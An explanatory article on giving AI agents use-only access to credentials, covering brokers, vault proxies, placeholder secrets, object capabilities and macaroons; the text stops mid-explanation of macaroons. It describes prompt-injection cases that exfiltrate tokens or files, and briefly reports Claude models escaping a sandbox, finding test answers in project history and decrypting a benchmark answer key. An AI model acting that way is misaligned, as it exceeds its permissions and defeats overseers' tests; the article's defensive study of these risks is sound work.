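# Giving AI agents capabilities they can exercise but never inspect

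## What does it mean to use something without reading it?

Use-only access lets a program use a resource through a fixed interface without being able to read or copy it. For example, the SIM card in a phone answers the network's challenges with a secret key that the phone cannot read. Computer scientists have studied this kind of access since at least the 1970s. It now matters for AI agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it run code and call online services over many steps. An agent often needs a password, a private dataset or another model to do its work, and it can leak anything it can read.

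### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to file a bug report or edit a document. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools to act with. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, divides an agent more finely into the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which everything runs. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person.

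Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted agent service, shows the machinery most clearly. In that service, a program called the harness runs the loop. It sends text to the model, receives a request to use a tool, passes the request to whatever carries it out, and returns the result to the model as text. Code that the model writes runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files.

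An agent therefore reads in two ways. The model reads whatever the harness puts into its context, the text from which it produces its next output. The code that the model writes reads whatever is accessible in the sandbox. Because the harness feeds that code's output back to the model, a single command can bring a password file from the sandbox into the context, and the password can then be copied elsewhere. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages among the places where a key can end up after a user pastes it into a chat.

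### Tickets and bearer credentials

In AI research, a "capability" is something a model can do, but security engineers use the word differently. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that, when presented, proves the right to access the object it names. The textbook *Capability-Based Computer Systems* describes the mechanism. A capability combines the identifier of one object (a file, a stretch of memory, a printer) with a set of rights over it, such as read-only access. The operating system keeps each program's capabilities in a list that the program cannot alter, and the program refers to each capability by its position in the list. Through the operating system, a program can pass a capability to another program or make a weaker version of it, but it cannot make one up or even name an object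 for which it holds no capability.

Most agents today use a cruder mechanism, the bearer credential, which is a password, key or token that works for anyone who has it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for using such tokens, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can, without having to prove anything further, such as control of a cryptographic key.

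Being able to read the token is therefore equivalent to being able to use it. A program that has seen it once can use it now, use it next week from another machine, or give it to a stranger, who can use it equally well. The owner can shorten the token's lifetime (the sample token in the standard lasts an hour) or narrow its scope, meaning the set of actions, targets and times for which it is valid. Both measures limit what a thief can do with the token, but they don't make it harder to copy.

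### One agent, with and without the token

Suppose an agent looks after the documentation of a project on GitHub, the code-hosting site. It compares the code with the manual and, where they disagree, files an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests. In the simplest set-up, the owner generates a personal access token and stores it in an environment variable, a named value that any program in the sandbox can read.

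GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* tells owners to treat these tokens like passwords, with good reason. The command line also asks for a username, but uses only the token for authentication. Tokens can last indefinitely unless an organisation sets a maximum lifetime. An older "classic" token gives access to every repository, or project store, that its owner can access. Owners can restrict the newer fine-grained tokens to chosen repositories and particular permissions, such as writing issues.

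Now suppose somebody opens an issue containing a few sentences addressed to the agent. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent reads to make it serve a person other than its user. In Anthropic's example, one email in an inbox contains an order to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The planted instructions and the owner's instructions both reach the model as text, and training a model to keep them apart helps a great deal but doesn't fully work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on one benchmark, rising to 5 or 6% when the attacker could make a hundred attempts and adapt them.

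If an agent can read a token in its sandbox, an attacker may need to hijack the agent only once, because the stolen token can then be used without it. GitHub describes this risk in *Under the hood* (2026), an account of the security of its own agent product. By default, everything in one of its automated jobs shares a single trust domain, and every process on the machine can see the tokens and keys. An agent hijacked by prompt injection that can run commands could find them and send them to a website, or encode them in a public issue. Anthropic had the same problem in its first hosted design, which ran the model's code in the same container as the credentials. An attacker who obtained those tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions and given them work.

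The use-only version of the documentation agent follows GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. The agent uses a tool to request an issue, supplying a title and some text. After the agent exits, a separate job, which does have permission to write issues, creates the issue. The owner sets the rest in advance: how many issues one run may create (one by default), a prefix for every title, the labels, and the target repository. Filters check the text for secrets and unwanted content before the job creates the issue. The agent receives only an identifier confirming that the system has recorded the request, which doesn't guarantee that the issue will be created. Planted instructions can still reach and steer this agent, but the sandbox contains no token that it could send anywhere.

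In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a comparable arrangement, a product of their own company. Sandboxed code sent a request to GitHub and got an authenticated response without supplying a credential. Across two experiments, searches of the environment variables and twelve well-known credential locations found no key, and three outside services that echo back whatever they receive had received none. All 16 probes came out as expected. The GitHub request is a working example of code using an account without holding its key, but the test was small, and a search for familiar key formats can miss an unfamiliar one.

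### An exact definition

In the ideal case, a resource *s* (a token, a dataset or a model) sits in a sealed box. Each time the holder passes in a call *x* that the owner permits, the box returns an answer *f*(*s*, *x*). It rejects all other calls and lets nothing else out. Access to a real system is use-only if anything the holder can learn about *s* from that system could also be worked out from the ideal box's answers.

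A real system can reveal information through leftover files, log entries, error messages and response times, and the definition covers all of them. A service that keeps a token out of the sandbox but prints it in an error message fails the definition. Cryptographers define the security of many protocols by the same kind of comparison with an ideal. The box is half a century older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder called it a protected subsystem. Only its own procedures can access the data inside, and outsiders can call those procedures only at designated entry points.

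The definition leaves the choice of *f* to the designer, and a bad choice gives no protection. A box that returns the token on request, or something just as useful, still counts as sealed. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, propose a broker, a trusted program that holds a secret and performs permitted actions with it on the agent's behalf. Their first goal is that the agent obtain neither the secret nor any functional equivalent, such as a session token it could replay. A long series of innocent-looking answers may also let the holder reconstruct much of *s*, and sealing the box more tightly would not prevent this.

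The definition also doesn't restrict what the permitted calls do. GitHub points out that an agent with no secrets can still flood a project's maintainers with pointless issues. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats on a scale up to 25, before and after moving credentials out of the agent's reach. The danger from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the danger from a connection with excessive privileges fell only from 20 to 15, because a token with write authority keeps that authority wherever it is stored. The scores are the makers' own judgements rather than measurements, but the larger drop for the pasted secret is what we would expect from the definition.

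No real machine is an ideal box, so every claim of use-only access depends on certain parts working correctly. These parts form the trusted computing base, which NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. A part is "trusted" in the sense that the guarantee fails if the part fails, whether or not it deserves the trust. Jin and colleagues include the broker, the policy engine, the secret store and the audit system, and they also assume that the operating system keeps processes apart properly. GitHub relies on a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), the software that isolates containers, and several trusted containers that handle network traffic and credentials. Much of the appeal is that neither base includes the language model, so the secret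 stays hidden however the model behaves. A small base of long-used parts is preferable to a large new one. Across its agent products, Anthropic found that the standard isolation software held up, and that the flaws were in the components Anthropic had built around it.

### Where the boundary runs

In the GitHub example, the agent is outside the boundary and the token is inside. This arrangement works well for passwords and signing keys, since an agent hardly ever needs to know a key's value. The definition applies unchanged, with the agent as the holder.

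Data is often different, because an agent that has to summarise a folder of contracts will usually have to read them. Its owner may then put the agent inside the boundary with the data and restrict how data can leave. Saltzer and Schroeder called this confinement, where a borrowed program gets access to data but cannot release it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran entirely in a virtual machine that had access only to the folders its user had selected. The agent loop now runs outside the virtual machine, but the code the agent runs stays inside, under controls on which files and internet addresses it can reach. In this arrangement the agent reads everything, and the "holder" in the definition is whoever is outside the boundary and should learn only what the restrictions let out.

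It is hard to control where an agent can send data. A third party reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which the product needs to work. Anthropic's fix allows only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

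The sealed *s* can also be the weights of the agent's own model, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. A call *x* is then a prompt, and *f*(*s*, *x*) is the model's output. The harness, the tools and the people who run the machines need only the outputs. Running on its weights does not let the model read them, so an agent can depend entirely on weights that no part of it can copy.

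Real products mix these placements. GitHub's agent reads the repository from inside a firewalled container, while the credentials for GitHub and for the model are in other containers that the agent can't access.

### Who might attack

A boundary that stops one adversary may do nothing against another. The adversary with the least access is an outsider who plants instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. This person has no access to the machine, so the attack can work only through the agent's own permissions.

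A model can also misbehave when nobody has prompted it to. NIST lists this separately from injection and planted backdoors, noting that an uncompromised model may still game its instructions or pursue goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In one case, a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

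Users may also expose credentials, sometimes maliciously but more often through carelessness. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's defences had nothing anomalous to detect. Asking people for approval is a weak remedy, since users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw. Anthropic observes that if credentials never enter the sandbox, no user, model or outside attacker can cause them to leak from it.

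That reasoning doesn't cover the machine's operator, the cloud company or administrator who legitimately controls the hardware and operating system. An operator can ordinarily inspect the memory of any program on the machine, including a broker, so the operator may be able to read a token that the agent can't. An attacker who gains full administrator rights can see much the same. Jin and colleagues exclude attackers with such control from the threat model of their first version. They propose, as a later hardening step, moving the broker into a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose memory should stay unreadable even to the operating system.

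## How can an agent use a password or key it never sees?

Programs used keys they could not read long before AI agents existed. Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that generate keys and do the cryptography internally. A program sends the module a message and gets back a signature, or sends encrypted text and gets back the decrypted text. If a key is non-exportable, no command returns it. Cloud companies sell the same function as a key management service, and secret managers such as HashiCorp's Vault offer it in software.

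These services protect the key from theft, but the program that calls them chooses what to sign. As Jin and colleagues point out, they are designed for calling applications that are trustworthy. That is reasonable for a payroll program, which requests signatures only for the transfers its fixed code produces. An agent decides what to request while it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote. A hijacked agent could get a valid signature on something its owner never wanted, even with the module working as designed. When the caller is untrusted, whatever holds the key also has to check what each request would do.

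Designers disagree about how much checking is enough. Many programmers log in to remote machines with SSH keys, and a helper program on their computer holds the keys and signs on request. Docker's product for running coding agents in sandboxes connects the sandbox to this helper by default, according to its documentation, *Manage credentials*. Programs in the sandbox can then request signatures but can't read or copy a private key. Jin and colleagues rejected this arrangement for their broker, CapSeal, because an agent with a standing connection to the helper could use the key in ways that are hard to limit. CapSeal runs the remote command itself, after checking the machine, the user name, the start of the command and the number of arguments. It also compares the remote machine's identity key with a stored copy to detect impostors. Docker's approach works with existing Git tools, while CapSeal's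 requires people to change any workflow that depends on the helper.

Most online services accept bearer tokens rather than signatures, which makes keeping the credential from the agent harder. A module can safely give the caller a signature because it covers only one message, but a bearer token has to appear in the request itself. If the agent may not hold the token, a broker between the agent and the service has to add it to the request.

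### A brokered request, step by step

The documentation agent from earlier needs a GitHub token to file issues. If it is hosted by OpenAI, its owner can store the token in a vault outside the sandbox, along with a variable name and a list of approved hosts. The sandbox gets an environment variable with that name, but its value is a placeholder. Ordinary command-line tools can read the variable and put it in a request as usual, and an agent that prints it sees only the placeholder. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes the same technique, as does *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, from the documentation for the open-source agent OpenClaw.

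CapSeal gives the agent a session handle instead of the secret itself. The agent registers a session, then asks for permission to use a named secret for a stated purpose and within a stated scope. A policy engine grants the request, refuses it or requires further approval. The handle works only in that session, and the broker uses the operating system to identify the calling program, so a program can't simply claim to be another. Every call carries a rising sequence number, a single-use random value and a timestamp, so someone who records a valid call can't repeat it later.

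Next, the broker checks the request, above all its destination. Without that check, a hijacked agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server and the broker would fill in the real token. OpenAI's proxy supplies a secret only to host names the owner has approved, and only over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. A separate list determines which hosts the sandbox can contact at all. OpenAI's *Shell*, which covers a similar arrangement for hosted command lines, advises developers to approve only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data.

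If a system checks only the host, an agent can use a GitHub token to file an issue or delete a repository, as long as the token carries both permissions. CapSeal also checks the request's method (reading or submitting, for example), path, size and headers, then compares its body with a schema that lists the allowed fields and their types. It doesn't use the secret for a request that fails any of these checks. For the documentation agent, an owner could write a scope that permits only new issues in one project. Someone has to write such a scope for every service, which may be why the commercial products described here restrict secrets only by host.

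The broker then inserts the secret. HTTPS normally prevents anything between the sandbox and the service from reading or changing a request, so OpenClaw's proxy issues its own certificates, which OpenClaw configures the agent's programs to accept. The proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the secret and opens a new encrypted connection to the service. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and would reject the proxy's. The owner can exempt the hosts those programs contact, but then the proxy can't insert the secret, and the service receives a useless placeholder.

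The products differ in how tightly the owner can control where a secret goes. Anthropic's *Credentials*, the technical reference for the company's vaults, describes the most permissive settings.

| Product | Destinations an owner can approve | Where the proxy inserts the secret |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI vaults | Exact host names | Headers |
| Anthropic vaults | Up to 16 hosts, including wildcards, or every host the sandbox can reach | Headers or body |
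| Docker custom secrets | Host names, including wildcards | Chosen headers |
| OpenClaw | Exact host names | Web address, headers or body |

If an Anthropic customer approves every reachable host, only the sandbox's network rules limit where the secret can go. Inserting the secret into the request body suits services that expect a key there, but it is riskier because services often store the body's contents and show them to other people.

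The broker now makes the call and receives the reply, which may contain the secret. An error message might repeat the headers of the request that caused it. When Docker's proxy has inserted a custom secret, it searches the reply for that secret, in its original form and in three common encodings, and masks any copy it finds. It blocks partial replies and replies in encodings it doesn't support. Docker warns that this filtering can't guarantee secrecy, since a service could split a secret across several fields or transform it in some other way. OpenClaw also warns that an approved service may return the secret to the agent in plain text, so approving a host means trusting it not to send the secret back.

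The last step is a log entry. CapSeal links its entries cryptographically so later tampering can be detected. GitHub logs at every boundary in its agent product. The firewall records destinations, one proxy records calls to the model, and a gateway records tool use. GitHub also records when a program in the agent's container reads an environment variable. The owner can use these records to work out afterwards what the agent did with a credential it never saw, though they can't stop a request that is permitted but unwanted.

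Code inside the sandbox can't use a placeholder for calculations that need the real key, such as signing a request, because the real key replaces the placeholder only after the request has left the sandbox. For those cases, OpenAI advises developers to keep the key in their own application and let the agent call a function that does the signing. This setup resembles a small hardware security module in software, and the developer has to decide which messages it will sign.

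The procedure also offers no protection if the agent can reach another copy of the token. GitHub's coding agents need many of the compilers and other tools on a machine that also holds credentials, so GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files and hides selected folders behind empty ones. GitHub describes this as a trade-off between security and usefulness, since a stricter container would lack tools needed for coding.

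### Proxying or a short-lived token

In the requests described so far, the token never reaches the agent. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, compares this full proxying with giving the agent a temporary token. The document is an individual proposal in the form of an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The March version was set to expire on 30 September 2026.

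In the alternative design, the broker keeps the long-lived credential and uses it to obtain a narrowly scoped token that expires within seconds or minutes. The agent uses this token to call the service directly. The large cloud companies already issue such tokens, and GitHub can issue them for chosen repositories. Hartman recommends this as the main design, mostly for practical reasons. A proxy adds a network hop to every call, may become a bottleneck, and has to support every service's request format. If it fails, its agents lose access. Hartman would keep proxying for high-security settings and for services that can't issue short-lived tokens. As a last resort, the broker can give the agent the long-lived credential and schedule its revocation. This is the weakest of Hartman's designs because a failed revocation leaves the agent with a working key.

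An agent can read a temporary token and leak it while it remains valid, so the token doesn't provide use-only access. Hartman's *CB4A* (2026) ties each token to a temporary pair of cryptographic keys, and the service accepts the token only from a sender who can prove possession of the private key. Someone who steals only the token can't use it. The paper's threat analysis acknowledges that a thief who takes both the token and the private key defeats this protection, and an agent that can read the token from its own memory may be able to read the key too. The broker also can't reliably cancel a token early, because services may keep relying on an earlier decision to accept it.

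Anthropic considered narrow tokens for its own hosted agents but decided not to depend on them. Choosing a safe scope means guessing what a model won't be able to do with a limited token, and models keep getting more capable. This is a good reason not to rely on scope and lifetime alone, especially since an automated attacker can do a lot in a few minutes.

Some of Hartman's objections to proxying look weaker given the newer products. A proxy that only replaces a placeholder doesn't need to understand the format of each service's requests, but as a result it can't judge what a request does. Hartman's worry about a single point of failure still fully applies.

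Both designs fail if the agent can go around the broker. A hijacked agent won't choose to send its traffic through a proxy that restricts it, so Hartman wants firewall rules to block direct access to the services the broker covers. OpenClaw's limits on general traffic, for example, apply only to programs that follow the proxy settings, and a program can ignore those settings and connect directly. The secret is still safe in that case, because the program has only a placeholder to send. Hartman also suggests comparing each service's log with the broker's to find calls the broker didn't authorise, and planting canary credentials, which have no legitimate use and so reveal an intruder who tries to use them.

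Hartman's broker separates the component that approves requests from the component that handles credentials, so an intruder in one doesn't automatically control the other. CapSeal's broker both grants permissions and carries them out, which makes it simpler but loses that protection. Hartman's design also requires the agent to give a reason for each request. The reason goes into the log but doesn't affect the decision, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing one.

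Standards writers have not agreed on how to do this. In an Internet-Draft submitted in July 2026, Sweeney proposes combining existing mechanisms to keep the underlying OAuth token from the agent, and giving the agent a delegation limited to specific operations and resources.

### Anthropic's two patterns

Anthropic published its approach in April 2026, after separating the sandbox from the rest of its hosted agent service. The approach uses one pattern for Git, the version-control system most programmers store code in, and another for general tools.

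For Git, Anthropic bundles authentication with the resource. When a sandbox starts, the service uses the repository's access token to copy the code into it, then builds the authentication into the sandbox's Git remote, the setting that tells Git where to send and fetch changes. The agent can then send and fetch changes without handling the token. Whether this is use-only access depends on where the token is stored. A Git remote is ordinarily an entry in a configuration file that any program in the sandbox can read, so a token written there would be readable too. Anthropic's stated aim was to make tokens unreachable from the sandbox, which requires storing the token somewhere else.

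Anthropic runs a proxy for all Git traffic in Claude Code on the web, a hosted version of its programming agent. The agent's sandbox holds only a limited credential made for the proxy. The proxy checks this credential and the content of the request, including whether the agent is sending changes to the permitted branch, and only then attaches the real GitHub token. These checks can restrict the agent more tightly than a list of approved hosts could, and they are practical because Git is a single, well-understood protocol.

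Anthropic keeps credentials for other tools in a vault behind a proxy. These tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. When Claude calls a tool, the proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the service. The credential never reaches the sandbox or the harness. Anthropic later extended the vaults to command-line tools, using the placeholders described above. If the owner replaces a key, running sessions use the new one from their next call, whereas OpenAI's sandboxes need a new session to pick up the change.

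In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, a security reviewer who writes as hi120ki examined the service from its documentation in April 2026. The reviewer considered credential isolation the strongest part of the design but found two gaps. First, the vault can't reduce the permissions of a token it holds. If a Slack token allows both reading and posting, the vault can't limit it to reading. The owner can forbid the agent to use particular tools, but has to restrict the token itself when first obtaining it.

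The second gap is that Anthropic shares the credentials in a vault across a whole workspace, as its console warns customers. In hi120ki's example, Alice and Bob have both stored tokens for Notion, an online document service. When Bob starts a session and selects Alice's vault, the agent opens Alice's documents for him, even though he never sees her token. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. As a remedy, hi120ki published an interface that lets users register only their own credentials, and recommended that only administrators have access to the console.

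### Two tests

Few people have tested these designs experimentally. Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent its secret directly. One set of trials used prompts designed to make the agent reveal a web key or an SSH key. Another used prompts designed to make the agent use the credential outside its scope, such as for an unapproved address or command. A third set contained legitimate tasks, and all three systems completed every one.

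In the web key trials, both baselines leaked the key every time and CapSeal never did. This confirms that the prototype keeps the key from the agent as intended. The trials used fixed prompts and scripted drivers, so they don't measure how often an ordinary agent would leak a key. No system leaked an SSH key, so the test shows no advantage for CapSeal with SSH.

CapSeal shows no advantage against misuse either. The rate of unauthorised use was zero for CapSeal and both baselines, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 3.7%. The attempts failed even without a broker, so we can't tell whether CapSeal's checks would have stopped them. This is the more important gap in the evidence, because any proxy with a placeholder keeps a key out of the sandbox, and CapSeal adds the detailed checks on paths, bodies and commands.

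Speed is much less of a concern, because CapSeal adds very little to the time a language model takes to write a request. In 500 timed web requests per system, CapSeal raised the median time by 0.149 milliseconds, from 0.160 to 0.309. For SSH commands, it added 0.208 milliseconds to a median of about 7.5. Simplified reconstructions of two other defences, CaMeL and ClawKeeper, added 0.232 and 0.736 milliseconds to web requests. Jin and colleagues measured these times against local servers with no language model running, and the SSH figures leave out the time needed to log in. The results therefore cover the broker's own work but not the extra network trip to a remote proxy.

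The second test is a study by Kenney and colleagues of the vault that their own company, Corvic, sells. Its 16 successful probes included a check on whether the vault would send a credential to the wrong company. With a GitHub credential attached to the sandbox, the researchers called OpenAI's service, which replied that the request carried no authentication, so the vault had not sent it the GitHub token. The researchers also tried to reach the addresses where cloud providers hand out credentials to their own machines, and both attempts timed out.

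The study used two connectors, which are stored records that link a credential to a service. The one for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic data service didn't work. That service expects the key in the web address, but the vault was set to put it in a header, so the service rejected the request as having no key. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored this failure separately from the 16 security probes. But a central vault can hold a secret safely and still be set up wrongly. A frustrated user might then paste the key into the chat, which would defeat the purpose of the vault.

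The researchers didn't test what happens when an approved service redirects a request elsewhere, or when an attacker takes over an approved service. They also rated a vault as only a partial defense. They lowered the score for finding credentials in the sandbox from 20 to 4, and did the same for sending credentials to the wrong site. But the score for over-privileged connectors barely fell, making them the highest remaining threat, followed by prompt injection at 12. The study recommends separate read and write accounts, and a fixed policy outside the model that decides which actions to allow.

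### The broker as a target

A broker protects credentials by storing them in one place, but an intruder who breaks into that place can take them without hijacking any agent. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets of Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and advised affected users to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues, who recount the incident, caution that the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruders took or abused every secret, but Hugging Face still had to treat the stored credentials as potentially exposed.

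Hartman describes a larger case from March 2026 involving LiteLLM, a gateway that thousands of companies use to send requests to different AI providers. The gateway holds the keys for all of those providers. Attackers added code to its published packages that collected keys and passwords from machines running the compromised versions. By Hartman's account, the wider campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. The attackers didn't have to get around the gateway's rules about who could use which key, because their code ran on the machines where the keys were.

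Hartman rates only one of eleven threats as critical, the compromise of the broker that issues temporary tokens. The broker needs the real credential in memory while issuing them, and Hartman accepts that no design of this kind can avoid this. A full proxy has the same weakness at every call. A hardware security module can protect the stored copies of a credential, but it can't keep a bearer token hidden throughout a call, because the token itself must be sent to the service.

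The time that a secret spends in memory is easier to reduce. Hartman proposes that the broker erase each credential immediately after use and never cache it. Some products make compromises for convenience. Docker's proxy keeps a service key for 55 minutes by default after fetching it from an outside password manager, though the owner can set it to fetch the key for every use. OpenClaw stores secrets unencrypted in a database protected only by file permissions, and it recommends an external secret manager for users who need more protection.

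Designers can also divide the secrets among several components. GitHub uses three privileged containers: a firewall, a proxy that may hold the model's credentials, and a gateway that starts the tool servers. Only the gateway can access the tools' credentials. An attacker who broke into the proxy would therefore not automatically get the tools' credentials, although a flaw in the underlying machine could still expose everything.

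Concentration also makes failures more disruptive. Under Hartman's rules, the broker stops issuing credentials if its policy engine, vault or log becomes unavailable. Companies under pressure may then create undocumented ways around it, which would bring back the exposed keys that the broker replaced. The draft therefore includes an official emergency procedure. Two people must authorise it, it expires after 30 minutes by default, and it leaves a record for a compulsory review.

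After a breach, the owner has to cancel each token with the service that issued it, and until then anyone with a copy can keep using it. OpenAI warns that deleting a credential from the vault neither revokes the original token nor stops a running session.

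## What do object capabilities add to a hidden key?

A broker can hide a GitHub token from an agent without limiting what the token can do. Object capabilities, an older technique, limit a program by giving it a separate reference for each thing it may use. It can't act on anything else. The usual argument for them begins with a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records.

### The confused compiler

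*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a Fortran compiler kept in a system directory called SYSX and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also had the compiler write statistics on which language features people used to a file in SYSX, and gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

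The billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, so Tymshare lost its billing information.

The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did and used that right on the customer's behalf, which made it a confused deputy. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler was supposed to use the operators' authority to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use when opening a file.

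The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could check for the billing file's name and refuse to write to that file, but SYSX held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, and soon found that some applications needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

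With capabilities, the operators would give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the customer would pass it a reference to the debugging file. The compiler would write to each file through the reference it had received for that purpose, without using file names. A customer with no access to the billing file would have no reference to pass.

An agent with a well-hidden key can be in the same position as the compiler. Ntousakis's master's thesis at Brown University, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (2026), describes an attack on GitHub's official MCP server, which lets agents work on GitHub with a user-supplied key. The user asks an agent to deal with the open issues in a public repository, where an attacker has planted an issue asking for information about the repository's author from all the author's other repositories. The agent reads a private repository and publishes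 what it finds in the public one. The attacker doesn't need the key, because the agent can use it to read private repositories unrelated to the job.

### Where references come from

In an object-capability system, every capability is a reference to an object. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the software security company Semgrep, lists three ways a program can get one. The program can create the object, receive the reference from another program that has it, or have the reference from the start.

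*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes a model in which messages travel only along references. Alice can give Bob a reference to Carol only if she already has references to both of them. If no chain of references connects two groups of objects, none can arise later, so an owner can isolate a program by starting it without any connection to the rest of the system.

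These systems also have no ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Unix file permissions are ambient because a program requests a file by name, and the system allows or refuses the request without the program choosing a credential. The compiler's licence worked the same way. A program that has to select a reference for every action can keep track of what each reference is for. A careless program can still get this wrong, and Miller and colleagues compare it to someone who tries every key on the ring until the door opens.

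The documentation agent from earlier would start with one reference for reading the project and another for filing issues in it. If an attacker planted instructions to read a private repository, the agent would have no reference for doing so.

A program can do more than its list of references shows. Miller's *Robust Composition*, a 2006 doctoral thesis, distinguishes permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. Suppose Alice may write to a computer's password file and writes whatever Bob asks her to. Bob then has authority over the file without permission to access it.

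A program's exact authority is intractable to calculate because it depends on how all the other programs behave. Miller's practical answer is to use the known behaviour of a few relied-upon programs and assume the worst about the others. This approach suits agents because nobody can predict everything a language model will request, but a programmer can read and check a short wrapper between the model and a service.

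### Narrowing, revoking and sealing

A holder can attenuate a capability, which means passing on a weaker version. Morris (1973), in *Protection in Programming Languages*, explains how to do this with ordinary procedures. The programmer makes an object private to a procedure and gives out the procedure instead. Other programs can call the procedure but can't look inside it, so the programmer can, for example, allow them only to read the object or only to increase a number stored in it. The documentation agent's issue filer could be such a procedure, with the GitHub token as a private variable and only a title and text as inputs.

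A wrapper can also combine several objects. In Semgrep's example, a camera, a GPS receiver, a clock and a signing key become one object that produces signed photographs with a time and place. Its holder can't extract the raw camera images. A bug in the wrapper's code can weaken this protection. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) shows how to prove that such wrappers protect what they contain. Its authors checked all their results with Coq, a proof checker.

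If Alice wants to be able to revoke Bob's access to Carol, she creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch. She gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the switch. Bob's messages pass through both to Carol until Alice turns the switch off. Bob still has his reference to the forwarder, but it no longer reaches Carol. If he has passed it on to Ted, Ted loses access at the same time. Miller and colleagues trace this method to a 1974 thesis by Redell, and cite it against the common claim that capabilities can't be revoked.

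Sealing lets a program carry an object it can't open. In Morris's version, a function creates a matching pair of operations, Seal and Unseal. Applying Seal to an object *x* gives a sealed object *x*′. A program can store *x*′ or pass it on, but any attempt to use it directly produces an error. A program that has the matching Unseal can apply it to *x*′ to get *x* back.

Sealing also protects the program that opens the object. Unseal accepts only objects that came from the matching Seal, so nobody can substitute a fake. Morris illustrates this with numerical intervals, stored as pairs with the smaller number first. If only trusted code can seal a pair, and that code always puts the numbers in order, any program that unseals a pair can rely on the order without checking it.

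CHERI, a research processor design, provides sealing in hardware. Its pointers contain limits and permissions as well as a memory address, and the processor checks them at every use. According to the project's own guide, CTSRD-CHERI's *CHERI capabilities*, a program can neither modify a sealed pointer nor use it to access memory. CHERIoT (2025), the project that adapts CHERI to small embedded devices, describes how this works. Sealing marks the pointer with a type number. Trying to read through the sealed pointer triggers a fault, and trying to alter it produces an invalid pointer. Code with an unsealing key for the same type number can restore the original pointer.

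CHERIoT's scheduler decides which task runs next by choosing among sealed pointers to the tasks' saved states, but it can't read the states themselves. CHERIoT also uses sealed objects as permissions, for example to let a component connect to a single host and port. An audit tool lists these permissions, so the owner can check that a component may contact only the company's server.

This design also limits the damage from a break-in. CHERIoT's component for encrypted connections can reach a session's data only through the sealed pointer that the caller supplies. An attacker who takes over the component while it handles one session doesn't gain access to the others.

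### A macaroon, step by step

Web services need permissions that can travel inside a request. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced macaroons for this purpose in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon is a token whose permissions any holder can narrow. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute a message's code without the key, or recover the key from the code.

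In the paper's example, a service stores data in numbered chunks. It has a secret root key *K*. To issue a macaroon, it picks a random number *n* and computes a signature:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*)

The macaroon consists of *n* and *s*₀, and gives access to every chunk. Suppose the holder wants to give someone access only to chunks 100 to 500. The holder writes this restriction, called a caveat, and computes a new signature, using the old signature as the key:

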